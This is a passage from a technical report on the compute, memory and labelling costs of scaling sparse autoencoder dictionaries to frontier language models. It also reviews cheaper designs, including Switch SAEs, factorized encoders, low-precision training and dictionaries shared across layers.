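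Tensor parallelism divides the latents instead. Each processor holds the encoder and decoder vectors for its own latents and processes the whole batch. It adds up the contributions of those latents to get a partial reconstruction, and the processors then add their partial reconstructions together. For a batch of B activations, this involves B × D numbers, so the amount to exchange is smaller than with data parallelism by a factor of about

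2N / B

With 131,072 latents and a batch of 4,096, the factor is 64. The advantage grows with width, and the Gemma Scope team used tensor parallelism for all but its narrowest SAEs. With only 16,000 latents, the training step took less time than copying the whole batch to every processor, so dividing the batch was faster.

He, Shu and colleagues combined the two methods. Every GPU had its own copy of the language model and produced activations separately, while the SAE was split across the GPUs. This suited their hardware because producing activations was slower than training the SAE but took much less memory.

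Dividing the work poorly across chips either exhausts their memory or leaves some idle while they wait for others. Lieberum and colleagues report that training their SAE with 131,000 latents used about 51% of the chips' theoretical speed. At 45 milliseconds per batch, training it on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours on eight chips. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers with three sites each, so training one such SAE per site, at a single width and sparsity level, would take the same eight chips about four months.

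Separate SAEs for each layer don't need to communicate, so their total cost grows in proportion to the number of layers. Gemma Scope 2 also includes dictionaries that span several layers, where the cost can grow much faster. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. It therefore needs a decoder vector for each of those layers. With L layers and the same number of latents at each, the number of encoder and decoder matrices is

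L + L(L + 1)/2

compared with 2L for separate transcoders. That is 377 matrices instead of 52 for a model with 26 layers, and 2,015 instead of 124 for one with 62. This is probably why McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. For the larger ones, they trained crosscoders, another kind of multi-layer dictionary, on just four layers.

Even so, they had to split the decoder weights across many processors. They also saved training time by starting the multi-layer dictionaries from latents that the single-layer SAEs had learned, leaving out those that duplicated a latent from an earlier layer.

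### Computing only the active latents

An ordinary matrix multiplication in the decoder mostly multiplies by zero. If 50 of 131,072 latents are active, it uses all 131,072 decoder vectors, although the 50 for the active latents would give the same answer. A sparse kernel, which is a low-level program for the processor, skips the inactive latents, so the decoder in this example does about 2,600 times fewer multiplications.

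The reduction in computation for the whole SAE is much smaller. A training step has five large matrix multiplications. Two calculate the latents and the reconstruction, and three calculate the gradients for the encoder weights, the decoder weights and the strengths of the latents. Sparse kernels can shorten four of these, but the encoder must still calculate every latent to determine which are active. Sparse kernels therefore reduce the total arithmetic by a factor of at most about five, and the remaining computation still grows in proportion to the width. The speedup is usually smaller, because processors handle scattered memory less efficiently than contiguous blocks.

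Sparse kernels save more compute for dictionaries that span many layers, because most of those dictionaries' weights are in the decoders. The compute for the multi-layer dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 would otherwise grow with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues made it grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers by using a version of the kernels that Leo Gao developed at OpenAI. The kernels don't reduce the number of parameters, which still grows with the square.

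Sparse kernels help only when few latents are active. Many training methods start with a weak sparsity constraint and tighten it gradually, so early steps can be slower and use more memory than later ones.

### Keeping latents alive

A latent that doesn't fire has no effect on the reconstruction, so the ordinary loss provides no gradient to update it. Once no input makes it fire, it may never recover. It still uses compute, because the encoder has to evaluate it on every token.

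The risk grows with width because each latent fires less often and so gets fewer training updates. With 50 of 131,072 latents active per token, an average latent fires about once in 2,600 tokens, or one or two times in a batch of 4,096. With 50 of 16 million active, it fires about once in 320,000 tokens, or once every 78 batches.

Most of the runs start each encoder vector in the same direction as its decoder vector, as Gao and colleagues did for GPT-4, so each latent at first responds to the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. This doesn't carry over to transcoders, because their inputs and outputs have different distributions, and He, Shu and colleagues did not use it for theirs.

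Tightening sparsity gradually lets more latents learn early in training. Gemma Scope raised the sparsity penalty from zero over the first 10,000 steps, and its successor did so over 50,000. Llama Scope reduced the number of active latents per token from 4,096 to 50 over the first 10% of training. In a comparison at one layer, many latents in the SAE trained without this schedule did not begin to fire until about a third of the way through training. Both versions reached the same final loss, so comparing final losses alone would not have revealed the delay.

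Some teams also use an auxiliary loss for dead latents, like the second training loss in the GPT-4 run, so that training can adjust latents that don't affect the main loss. Deng and colleagues gave it a weight of 1/32 and report that almost all their SAEs ended with a negligible number of dead latents. He, Shu and colleagues rarely had a problem with dead latents and didn't use the auxiliary loss. But neither suite has a dictionary wider than 131,072 latents, so the best evidence that these methods work for millions of latents is the GPT-4 dictionary, where only 7% were dead.

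Percentages of dead latents from different runs are hard to compare because the tests use samples of different sizes. Llama Scope treats about 10% inactive latents as acceptable in a sample of 100,000 tokens, while OpenAI and Anthropic used samples of 10 million tokens.

Latents can also fire too often, which makes them harder to interpret. McDougall and colleagues penalized frequent firing and found that a strong penalty could eliminate all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. This improves the dictionary only if the model has no features that are active that often.

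### Collecting examples for each latent

To find out what a latent means, researchers need examples of text on which it fires. Anthropic collected these from a sample of 100 million tokens, dividing the text and the latents among many jobs. For each latent, a job recorded the tokens that activated it most strongly, plus ten times as many chosen at random from all the tokens that activated it. Another set of jobs then combined the results.

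The researchers also wanted to show how strongly each latent fired on the surrounding words. The activations for those words were scattered across the whole dataset, so a job that handled a few latents had to search through far more data than it needed. To fix this, Anthropic added a pass that copied the necessary activations into a separate file for each group of latents.

The work grows with both the number of latents and the number of tokens in the sample. Rare latents also need a larger sample. A latent that fires once in 12 million tokens fires about eight times in a sample of 100 million tokens, and one that fires once in a billion has a 90% chance of never firing in that sample.

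## Estimating the cost for a whole frontier model

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues judged that finding all the features in every layer of a model like Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model. They called this untenable and wrote that the field must find much more efficient algorithms. They made this judgement because they believed their dictionaries were orders of magnitude too small, but they didn't publish a calculation. The estimate below is original. It uses other published figures and round-number assumptions, so it is only good to an order of magnitude.

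### Compute for training

The standard unit of training compute is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Multiplying an activation of length D by the encoder vectors of N latents takes about 2 × D × N FLOP per token. A training step has five multiplications of this size. The SAE design of Gao and colleagues also subtracts a learned constant from the activation before encoding it, and the ordinary way of updating that constant adds a sixth. With T training tokens and L layers, the total is

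compute = 12 × D × N × T × L

Developers rarely disclose the dimensions of frontier models. Suppose that D is 10,000, the model has 100 layers, and each layer has its own dictionary. Suppose also that training takes 2,500 tokens per latent, the ratio for the GPT-4 dictionary with 16 million latents. The formula then becomes

compute = 3 × 10¹⁰ × N²

Compute grows with the square of the dictionary's width, N, because doubling the width doubles both the compute per token and the number of tokens needed.

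Sparse kernels shorten all but one of the six multiplications, so at best they reduce the total sixfold, to 5 × 10⁹ × N². The actual saving is smaller because the other steps still take some time, and the extra loss for dead latents adds about 10%. Implementation matters as much as the number of operations, since Gao and colleagues found that a naive version could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest sizes.

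| Latents per layer | Training tokens | Dense training, FLOP | With ideal sparse kernels, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 40 billion | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 34 million | 85 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 million | 250 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 300 million | 750 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 billion | 2.5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁷ |

### Comparison with training the model

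The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Repeating OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million latents on each of 100 layers would take about 37% of that compute with dense training, or 6% with ideal sparse kernels. At 34 million latents, the largest published width, dense training on the same 100 layers would take more compute than training GPT-4 did.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training the dictionaries would take the same amount of compute if each had about 320 million latents with sparse kernels, or 130 million with dense training. At a billion latents per layer, the dictionaries would take 10 times as much compute as Grok 4 if trained with sparse kernels and 60 times as much if trained without them.

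Anthropic's judgement was about a smaller model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Epoch AI's table has no training compute estimate for Sonnet, but puts the larger Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch inferred this rough figure from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. If Sonnet needed about 340 million latents per layer, ten times as many as the largest dictionary had, training them with sparse kernels would take about 36 times as much compute as training Opus. If Sonnet were half as wide and half as deep as assumed here, it would still take nine times as much. Anthropic's judgement therefore holds if its dictionaries were too small by at least a factor of ten.

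The conclusion is less certain for a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4. The largest Claude dictionary has 11.7 million alive latents, far below the break-even width of 320 million. Extrapolating to concepts that appear once in a billion tokens gives a billion alive latents, well above the break-even width. No measurement shows how many alive latents a complete dictionary would have, and the number could be between 11.7 million and a billion or beyond that range.

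The break-even width also rises over time. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. If D and L stayed the same, the break-even width would grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, per year. But larger models probably have longer activation vectors, and Gao and colleagues found that they need more latents to reach the same error, so the compute needed for dictionaries does not necessarily shrink relative to the compute used to train the model.

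A very large data center could run the sparse version. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip ran at 40% of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the site could train 100 million latents per layer in two days and a billion in about seven months. Dense training for a billion would take more than three years.

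### Different assumptions about data

The number of training tokens is one of the least certain inputs. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that increasing tokens as N^0.65, where N is the number of latents, is enough for the average error to level off. Under the frequency model, tokens must increase as N^1.5 for an SAE to learn the rarest discrete features at a = 0.5. The table applies both rules from the same starting point, 40 billion tokens for 16 million latents, and assumes ideal sparse kernels.

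| Growth of tokens with width | 100 million latents per layer, FLOP | 1 billion latents per layer, FLOP | Latents per layer at Grok 4's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| N^0.65 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 600 million |
| N | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 320 million |
| N^1.5 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁸ | 170 million |

The three rules give costs for a billion latents that differ by a factor of more than 30, but the width at which the cost equals Grok 4's varies by less than a factor of four. Under all three rules, a billion latents would cost more than Grok 4 and 100 million would cost less.

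The slowest rule probably underestimates the tokens needed to learn rare features. With a billion latents, it sets the training data at 590 billion tokens, so a feature that is active once in a billion tokens would occur about 590 times. If the ratio of tokens to latents stayed constant, the feature would occur 2,500 times. Nobody has measured how many occurrences an SAE needs at this scale. The starting token count may also be too low, because OpenAI stopped training its largest dictionary before it converged. If convergence would have taken five times as many tokens, the compute figures in the table would be five times higher, and the widths at Grok 4's cost would be two to three times smaller.

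Dead latents add to the cost. If only 35% of latents stayed alive, as in Anthropic's largest dictionary, a dictionary would need 2.9 billion latents to have a billion alive. Training it would cost about three times as much as training one with no dead latents if the number of tokens depended only on the alive latents, or about eight times as much if it depended on all of them. With 7% dead, as in the GPT-4 dictionary, the extra cost is at most about 16%.

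The total cost is proportional to each of the other inputs. It would halve if the model had half as many layers, or if dictionaries were trained on only every second layer. Since the residual stream carries information forward, a dictionary at one layer can capture much of what earlier layers computed. But Templeton and colleagues warn that a feature may be spread across several layers, and a dictionary at one layer can't recover the part that later layers add. If tokens grow in proportion to latents, a tenfold error in any one of these inputs changes the break-even width about threefold.

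### Setting a target for reconstruction

The calculation so far starts from a target number of latents. The formula Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 instead gives the compute directly from a target explained variance. The table assumes 100 layers that all behave like the one they measured. The fitted error floor is uncertain, so the last column uses a version of the formula without a floor, matched to the original's error and slope at the edge of the tested range.

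| Explained variance at every layer | Compute relative to GPT-4's pretraining, with floor | Without floor |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 3% | 3% |
| 85% | 44 times | 7 times |
| 90% | 80 billion times | 16,000 times |

Only the first row is within the range of the experiments. The number for 90% is enormous because the fitted floor allows at most 91%, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. But between 80% and 85%, both versions rise from a few percent of GPT-4's compute to several times GPT-4's compute. Raising the standard by five percentage points can therefore change whether the dictionaries take more compute than the model.

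### Memory and storage

A dictionary with a billion latents has 20 trillion parameters at D = 10,000. At 16 bytes per parameter, training the dictionary for one layer takes 320 terabytes of memory. That alone would fill the memory of 4,000 processors with 80 gigabytes each.

The encoder's outputs also need memory. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens for most of their experiments and found that these outputs took up much of it. With a billion latents and the same batch size, the outputs would take up about 260 terabytes at 2 bytes each. Developers could process the batch in smaller pieces, but large batches limit the share of time that processors spend communicating.

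The OpenAI team split its largest SAE into 512 parts. At the same number of latents per part, a billion latents would need about 32,000 parts. Splitting is harder with a TopK SAE, because each processor computes the strengths of only its own latents. To find the k strongest overall, the processors have to exchange their top candidates on every step. The team reduced this traffic by limiting how many candidates each processor could send.

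Developers can train the dictionaries one layer at a time, so they don't need memory for all 100 at once. They do need to store the finished dictionaries, which take 40 terabytes each at 2 bytes per weight, or 4 petabytes for the whole set.

Storing all the training activations takes far more space. For 2.5 trillion tokens, one layer's activations take up 50 petabytes at 2 bytes per number, nearly half of what Google DeepMind stored for all of Gemma Scope 2. For 100 layers, the total is 5,000 petabytes.

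Reusing activations could considerably reduce the storage needed. Koriagin and colleagues report that it cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64, but the largest reductions came from runs with many more training tokens per latent than assumed here. In their run with 64,000 latents and 2,000 tokens per latent, the factor was 4 to 8. With that reduction, one layer would need 6 to 12 petabytes. The stored activations would include only about 300 to 600 occurrences of a feature that is active once in a billion tokens, and repeating them might not make up for having so few distinct examples.

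The alternative is to store nothing and run the language model whenever the SAE needs activations. Running the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Even if it used a trillion parameters for each token, which is probably too high for these dimensions, one pass over 2.5 trillion tokens would take 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.1% of the compute for sparse training. Training the dictionaries one layer at a time would require 100 passes. Each pass could stop at the layer being trained on, so the total would be about 50 full passes, or 5% of the compute for sparse training. Recomputing activations therefore adds relatively little compute at this width, because the dictionaries are so much larger than the model.

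### Describing the latents

Training gives each latent a direction but no description. With a billion latents at each of 100 layers, there are 100 billion to describe, so a language model would have to write nearly all the descriptions. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 70B describe each latent from 40 short passages that activate it, with the activating tokens marked. They estimate that this costs $200 per million latents.

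Checking the descriptions costs much more than writing them. Each of the following tests gives a model the description and asks it to predict something about the latent:

- In detection, the model judges whether a whole passage activates the latent.
- In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the latent.
- In simulation, an older method, it predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token.

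Embedding scoring is cheaper than all of these. It uses a small model to turn descriptions and passages into vectors, then compares the vectors. The prices below come from Paulo and colleagues and are for checks that use 100 passages per latent.

| Task and model | Price per million latents | 100 million latents per layer | 1 billion latents per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, Llama 3.1 70B | $200 | $2 million | $20 million |
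| Embedding score, small model | $500 | $5 million | $50 million |
| Detection, Llama 70B | $5,880 | $59 million | $590 million |
| Fuzzing, Llama 70B | $6,760 | $68 million | $680 million |
| Fuzzing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $62,000 | $620 million | $6.2 billion |
| Simulation token by token, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2.2 million | $22 billion | $220 billion |

The $200 figure looks low. The fuzzing price implies a rate of about 34 cents per million tokens, at which the 40 passages of 32 tokens each would alone cost about $440 per million latents. Correcting this would barely change the total, because checking accounts for most of it.

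In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that interpreting the 1.5 million latents in a set of GPT-2 dictionaries would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about $200,000 with earlier methods. At the same rates, 100 billion latents would cost $87 million, $570 million and $13 billion. Interpretations of the same quality would probably cost less today. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level.

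Compute is easier to compare than prices. Llama 70B uses about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so describing a latent and scoring it by fuzzing takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Labelling 100 billion latents this way would take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than half the compute used to train Grok 4 but only 6% of the compute needed to train the dictionaries with sparse kernels. With 34 million latents per layer, labelling would take about 10²⁵ FLOP, more than training the dictionaries. Labelling compute grows in proportion to the number of latents, while training compute grows with its square, so labelling takes more compute than training only for fairly narrow dictionaries. Reusing the computation for repeated parts of the prompt would lower the labelling figures by up to about two-thirds.

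Instead of checking every description, researchers could score a random sample to estimate overall quality, or describe latents only when they need them. Templeton and colleagues note that finding the latents relevant to a task usually takes one or a few well-chosen prompts. But someone who wants to search a complete list for unexpected features needs a reliable description of every latent.

Evidence on the quality of the descriptions is mixed. Paulo and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection, but only 0.32 for embedding scoring, the cheapest method. Using a more expensive model to write the descriptions may not help much, because those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than those from Llama. When EleutherAI had a model write new sentences from the descriptions, a significant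 fraction of the descriptions yielded no sentence that activated the corresponding latent. Either the model wrote poor sentences or the descriptions left out something essential.

Some latents are hard to describe from the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues give the example of one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation but activates on text with no simple pattern. To describe such a latent, researchers have to strengthen it and examine what the model writes. The pipeline also shows only 32 tokens at a time, so it can miss latents that depend on longer passages.

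Collecting enough examples to describe a rare latent takes a great deal of text. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 15% of the latents in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 latents never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. If a latent fires once in a billion tokens, collecting 40 examples takes about 40 billion tokens. Running the encoders of all 100 dictionaries over that much text takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times GPT-4's training compute. Developers could save most of this compute by recording examples near the end of the dictionaries' training, when the encoders are running anyway.

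### Connections between latents

A list of described latents doesn't explain how the model computes one feature from others. To explain that, researchers also want to find the circuits, the connections through which latents at one layer affect latents at a later one. Templeton and colleagues expect the number of features and circuits to be a problem even if researchers solve every other difficulty.

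The number of possible connections between latents grows with the square of the dictionary width. If each layer has a billion latents, two layers have 10¹⁸ possible connections, and 100 layers have about 5 × 10²¹ pairs of latents in different layers. For latents in the residual stream, the inner product of the earlier latent's decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction measures the direct connection between them. Calculating all of these would take about 10²⁶ FLOP, much less than training the dictionaries. But storing the results at 2 bytes each would take 10 zettabytes, about 90,000 times as much data as Gemma Scope 2 stored, so researchers would have to keep only the strongest connections.

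The strongest connections may not be the most important, because two directions can overlap through superposition even if their latents rarely fire together. Researchers can avoid much of this by studying one text at a time. With 100 active latents in each of 100 layers, a token has about 10,000 active latents, which form about 50 million pairs. That is manageable for a single token, but attention also connects latents at different positions, and the result explains only the text studied. Templeton and colleagues add that the attention parts of a layer may have their own form of superposition, with features spread across several attention heads, the units that move information between positions. A residual-stream dictionary of any width wouldn't separate those features.

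## Experiments with cheaper and narrower dictionaries

Some researchers have tried to train dictionaries of the same width with less compute or memory. Others look only for the features they need rather than all of a model's features. Nearly all published tests of either approach used small language models and dictionaries with fewer than a million latents.

### Sending each activation to part of the dictionary

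With sparse kernels, the training step that takes the most compute is the encoder, which still compares every activation with every latent. A mixture of experts avoids most of these comparisons. It splits the dictionary into smaller ones, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each activation to one expert.

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this idea to SAEs. Their router gives every expert a probability and sends the activation only to the most probable one, which is an ordinary TopK SAE. The design then multiplies that expert's output by its probability, so that training can adjust the router along with everything else. An extra loss term encourages the router to use all the experts about equally. With N latents divided among E experts, training takes about

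12 × D × N / E + 6 × D × E

An ordinary SAE uses 12 × D × N FLOP per activation. Dividing the latents among experts reduces this, but the router adds some computation. The addition is small when there are few experts, but in the most divided version, with 24,576 latents in 128 experts, it lowers the saving from 128-fold to 96-fold.

On GPT-2 Small, with 32 active latents per token, Switch SAEs often reached the same error as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute, but they needed more latents. At equal width, they reconstructed activations less accurately, though the difference was small in the residual stream. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, explained variance was 95.5% for a Switch SAE with eight experts and 96.1% for a TopK SAE. The difference was larger elsewhere in the network, such as on the output of one GPT-2 MLP, where explained variance was 73% for the Switch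 SAE and 78% for the TopK SAE.

The likely reason is duplication. A common feature can appear in any kind of text, so every expert that handles such text needs its own latent for it. In the Switch SAEs, 5 to 10% of latents had a near-copy, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, while the TopK SAEs had none. The number of latents in a Switch SAE is therefore an even less reliable estimate of the number of features. Mudide and colleagues expect the disadvantage at equal width to matter less in large dictionaries because it shrank as they added latents, though the widest dictionary they describe has about 197,000 latents.

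Routing might also make rare features harder to learn, and this would barely affect the average error. Suppose a feature occurs 2,500 times in the training data. If the router spreads those occurrences evenly over 64 experts, each expert gets only about 39 examples. This problem doesn't arise if the router sends them all to the same expert.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) got a less favorable result in *Beyond Redundancy*. On GPT-2, their Switch SAE with 24,576 latents did not beat a TopK SAE that used the same compute and had only 768. The two studies may not conflict, because their experts differed in size. Each expert had 768 latents in Xu and colleagues' experiments and 24,576 in the equal-compute tests of Mudide and colleagues, and a narrow expert has little room left for other features once it has copied the common ones.

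Xu and colleagues' own design sends each activation to at least two experts and keeps the strongest latents across all of them. General and specific features can then sit in different experts, which reduces the need for duplicate features. The design also multiplies each encoder vector's difference from its expert's average by a learned factor. This may make good solutions easier to reach, though it doesn't let the SAE represent anything new, since training could change the vectors directly. With 32 to 128 active latents, the design's error was 37 to 43% lower than the next-best design's at the same compute. On biomedical text, however, its reconstructions preserved GPT-2's predictions only about as well as the 768-latent TopK SAE's did.

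*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes a related way to save computation, by building a hierarchy of general and specific features into the SAE.

A dictionary that needs fewer operations can still take longer to train. *The Router Already Knows* (2026) reports a partitioned dictionary that compares each activation with a sixteenth as many latents as the full version, yet took 10 to 16% more processor time to train. The cause is unclear, but possible causes include moving activations to the right part of the dictionary, multiplying many small matrices inefficiently, and updating all the weights at every step. Specially written code might remove some of this overhead. Mudide and colleagues expect training time to fall most on big clusters, where each expert can have its own processor.

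### Building latents from shared parts

A factorized encoder makes the encoder smaller for every activation. In Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, the design divides the dictionary into groups, each with m units of one kind and n of another. Every pair of units, one of each kind, forms a latent. If the encoder gives the two units the values u and v, the strength of the latent is

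√(u × v) if u and v are both positive, and 0 otherwise

The encoder therefore computes m + n values to get m × n latents. A group with four units of each kind has 16 latents but needs only eight comparisons.

In one group, a unit responded to the suffix "-like", to geographical directions and to spiritual ideas. It produced a latent for directions and regions when paired with a unit for regional descriptions, and a latent for spirituality and consciousness when paired with a unit for spiritual concepts. The latents had clearer meanings than the units that formed them.

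Kurochkin and colleagues trained these SAEs on Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, with up to 65,536 latents. They could cut the encoder's computation by more than 40% while losing less than one percentage point of explained variance. The version with m = 1 matched ordinary SAEs most closely, but it doesn't reduce computation because it needs n + 1 comparisons to produce n latents. For larger m, automatic interpretability scores matched or exceeded those of ordinary SAEs, and feature absorption tended to be lower.

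The decoder keeps a separate direction for every latent, so even a very small encoder can't reduce the number of parameters by more than half. The design also relies on useful features coming in grids of combinations, and where they don't, some pairs may be of little use. Because every latent is built as a combination, the dictionary's width is even weaker evidence of how many independent features the model has.

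### Training with fewer bits

Low-precision training uses fewer bits for each value, which mainly saves memory. The number of latents and operations stays the same. Ordinary training takes 16 bytes per parameter, half of them for the Adam algorithm's two running averages. Storing parameters and gradients in 16 bits and the averages in 8 bits reduces this to six bytes.

*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* from the interpretability company Goodfire compares eleven combinations of numerical precision on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and trained on 500 million tokens. Goodfire reports 72 matched SAEs, although eleven combinations, two models and three random seeds would give 66.

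To test quality, the researchers used a few latents at a time to classify text in 113 tasks. The score was the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. With 8-bit averages, the score fell by 0.0027 on Gemma and 0.0015 on Qwen. Both drops are smaller than the difference between full-precision runs with different seeds. Four-bit averages lowered the score on both models by more than chance would explain.

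A second test, on the first token of each text, gave a very different result. The team had left these tokens out of training, and in Gemma their activations are about 14 times as long as usual. SAEs with 8-bit averages reconstructed these activations with 23 times the error of the full-precision SAEs. SAEs with 16-bit weights and full-precision averages showed no such increase in error, so the problem lies in the 8-bit averages.

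Ordinary rounding can repeatedly erase small updates. Stochastic rounding avoids this by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. For example, it rounds 0.3 up to 1 30% of the time and down to 0 otherwise. This reduced the error on the long activations from 23 times that of full precision to about twice, and made each step take 1.6% longer.

These tokens are rare as a share of all tokens, but every text begins with one. The problem is the length of their activations. Another group of tokens left out of training had shorter activations than usual, and every level of precision handled it about as well as full precision. The test therefore doesn't show whether low precision loses latents for rare concepts, which matter most for a complete dictionary.

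Low precision can also change the sparsity of an SAE without any sign in the training loss. In SAEs with a learned threshold for each latent, 8-bit averages raised the number of active latents from 17 to 70 under otherwise identical settings, because rounding erased most of the updates to the thresholds. Keeping full-precision averages for the thresholds alone largely fixed this, though Goodfire tested the fix with only one seed.

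Storing weights in 16 bits and averages in 8 bits let an SAE with 262,144 latents run 1.4 times as fast as at full precision, with 45% of the memory. A second technique recomputes large intermediate results instead of storing them, which halves the memory again but makes each step 30 to 40% slower. Using both, Goodfire ran an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on a single H100 GPU for 200 steps. At that speed, a full run with 2,500 tokens per latent would take about six days. Goodfire tested quality only up to 524,288 latents.

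For the hypothetical dictionary with a billion latents, training one layer would take 120 terabytes of memory instead of 320. That would still fill the memory of 1,500 processors with 80 gigabytes each.

### Sharing a dictionary between layers

Neighboring layers have similar activations in the residual stream, so in *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE for each group of similar layers. They grouped layers by the average angle between each pair's activations, then trained each SAE on activations from randomly chosen layers in its group.

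For three Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, six to nine groups of layers were enough. This reduced total compute by 43 to 54% and raised the unexplained variance by about 1.5 percentage points. A fairer comparison is with narrower SAEs, one per layer, that use the same total compute as the shared SAEs. The shared SAEs did better in all three models. In the largest, they left 18.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 18.8% for the narrower SAEs, and did less damage to the model's predictions. A single SAE for all the layers used the least compute but had the highest error.

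The saving could disappear if the aim is to find every feature. In the experiments, a shared SAE was as wide as an SAE for one layer. But if some features exist in only one layer of a group, the shared SAE must be wider to include them all, and compute grows with the square of the width. For a group of three layers, a shared SAE about 1.7 times as wide would take as much compute as three separate SAEs. The experiments measured average error, so they don't show how much wider the shared SAE would have to be.

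Another way to combine layers is a crosscoder, in which each latent has a separate encoder and decoder vector for each layer, so it can represent a feature whose direction changes from one layer to the next. In 2024, Anthropic compared one crosscoder trained on all the layers of an 18-layer model with separate SAEs for each layer. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which suggests that the SAEs had learned many features several times. But at large budgets the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss as the SAEs, because each latent has vectors for all 18 layers.

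Cross-layer transcoders have a similar drawback, because their latents also need vectors for many layers. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic used them to follow a model's computation from input to output. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents across all layers, fewer than the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had for one layer. About 235 latents were active per token, and the normalized error was about 22%. For a smaller 18-layer model, a transcoder with 10 million latents had an error of about 11.5%. When this transcoder replaced the model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same in only about half of cases.

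Anthropic also estimated the compute needed for public models. Training 2 million latents on a billion tokens would take 210 H100-hours for Gemma 2 2B. Training 5 million latents on 3 billion tokens would take 3,844 H100-hours for Gemma 2 9B, about 18 times as many. For a model with 100 layers, a cross-layer transcoder would have 26 times as many weights as separate transcoders with the same number of latents. These designs can reduce the number of latents that researchers have to label and make circuits easier to follow, but they don't reduce the compute needed for training.

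### What the savings add up to

| Method | Reported saving | Widest dictionary tested for quality | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch SAE | About 90% of compute at equal error | 197,000 latents | Accuracy at equal width; some latents are copies |
| Factorized encoder | Over 40% of encoder compute | 65,536 latents | Up to one point of explained variance |
| Low precision | 55% of memory; 1.4 times the speed | 524,288 latents | Accuracy on very long activations |
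| One SAE per group of layers | 43 to 54% of compute | 32,768 latents | About 1.5 points of explained variance |

These figures can't validly be multiplied together to give a combined saving of about 50 times. A saving that large would more than close the gap for a billion latents per layer, which would take about ten times Grok 4's training compute even with ideal sparse kernels.

Switch SAEs give the largest saving, measured at the same average error. The estimate for a billion latents is instead based on the assumption that each rare concept needs its own latent, and a dictionary with many duplicate latents must be wider to fit all the concepts.

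Factorized encoders and routers both reduce the encoder's computation. Once a router has done this, other computation can take up most of the time, so shrinking the encoder further saves little. Kurochkin and colleagues combined the two, using eight experts on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. In most settings, the combination reconstructed activations as well as the Switch SAE alone, but with JumpReLU and about 32 active latents, the factorized encoder lowered explained variance from 81% to 79%.

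Low precision makes operations faster but doesn't reduce their number. The time estimate for a very large data center already assumed a chip speed that H100s reach only with 16-bit numbers, so applying this gain to it would count the gain twice. Sharing SAEs between layers saves compute only if the shared dictionary doesn't need to be much wider.

If the Switch saving carried over in full, it alone would bring the compute for a billion latents per layer down to about the amount used for Grok 4. The factorized encoder alone would leave it at about six times that amount, and layer groups alone at about five times. However, a billion latents is about 1,900 times as many as in the widest dictionary in the table, and none of these studies tested whether the dictionaries that take less compute still find concepts that occur once in millions of tokens. Replaying stored activations saves storage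 but not training compute.

### Dictionaries for one subject

Researchers who care about one subject can avoid much of this computation. Muhamed and colleagues' specialized SAEs covered more rare physics terms than a general SAE of the same width, partly because of the text they were trained on. The team also changed the loss to give more weight to the activations that the SAE reconstructs worst, so that common, easy ones don't dominate training. In a test on short biographies, they used a specialized SAE to remove information about gender from a classifier that predicts occupations. Accuracy for the worst-performing group rose by 12.5%.

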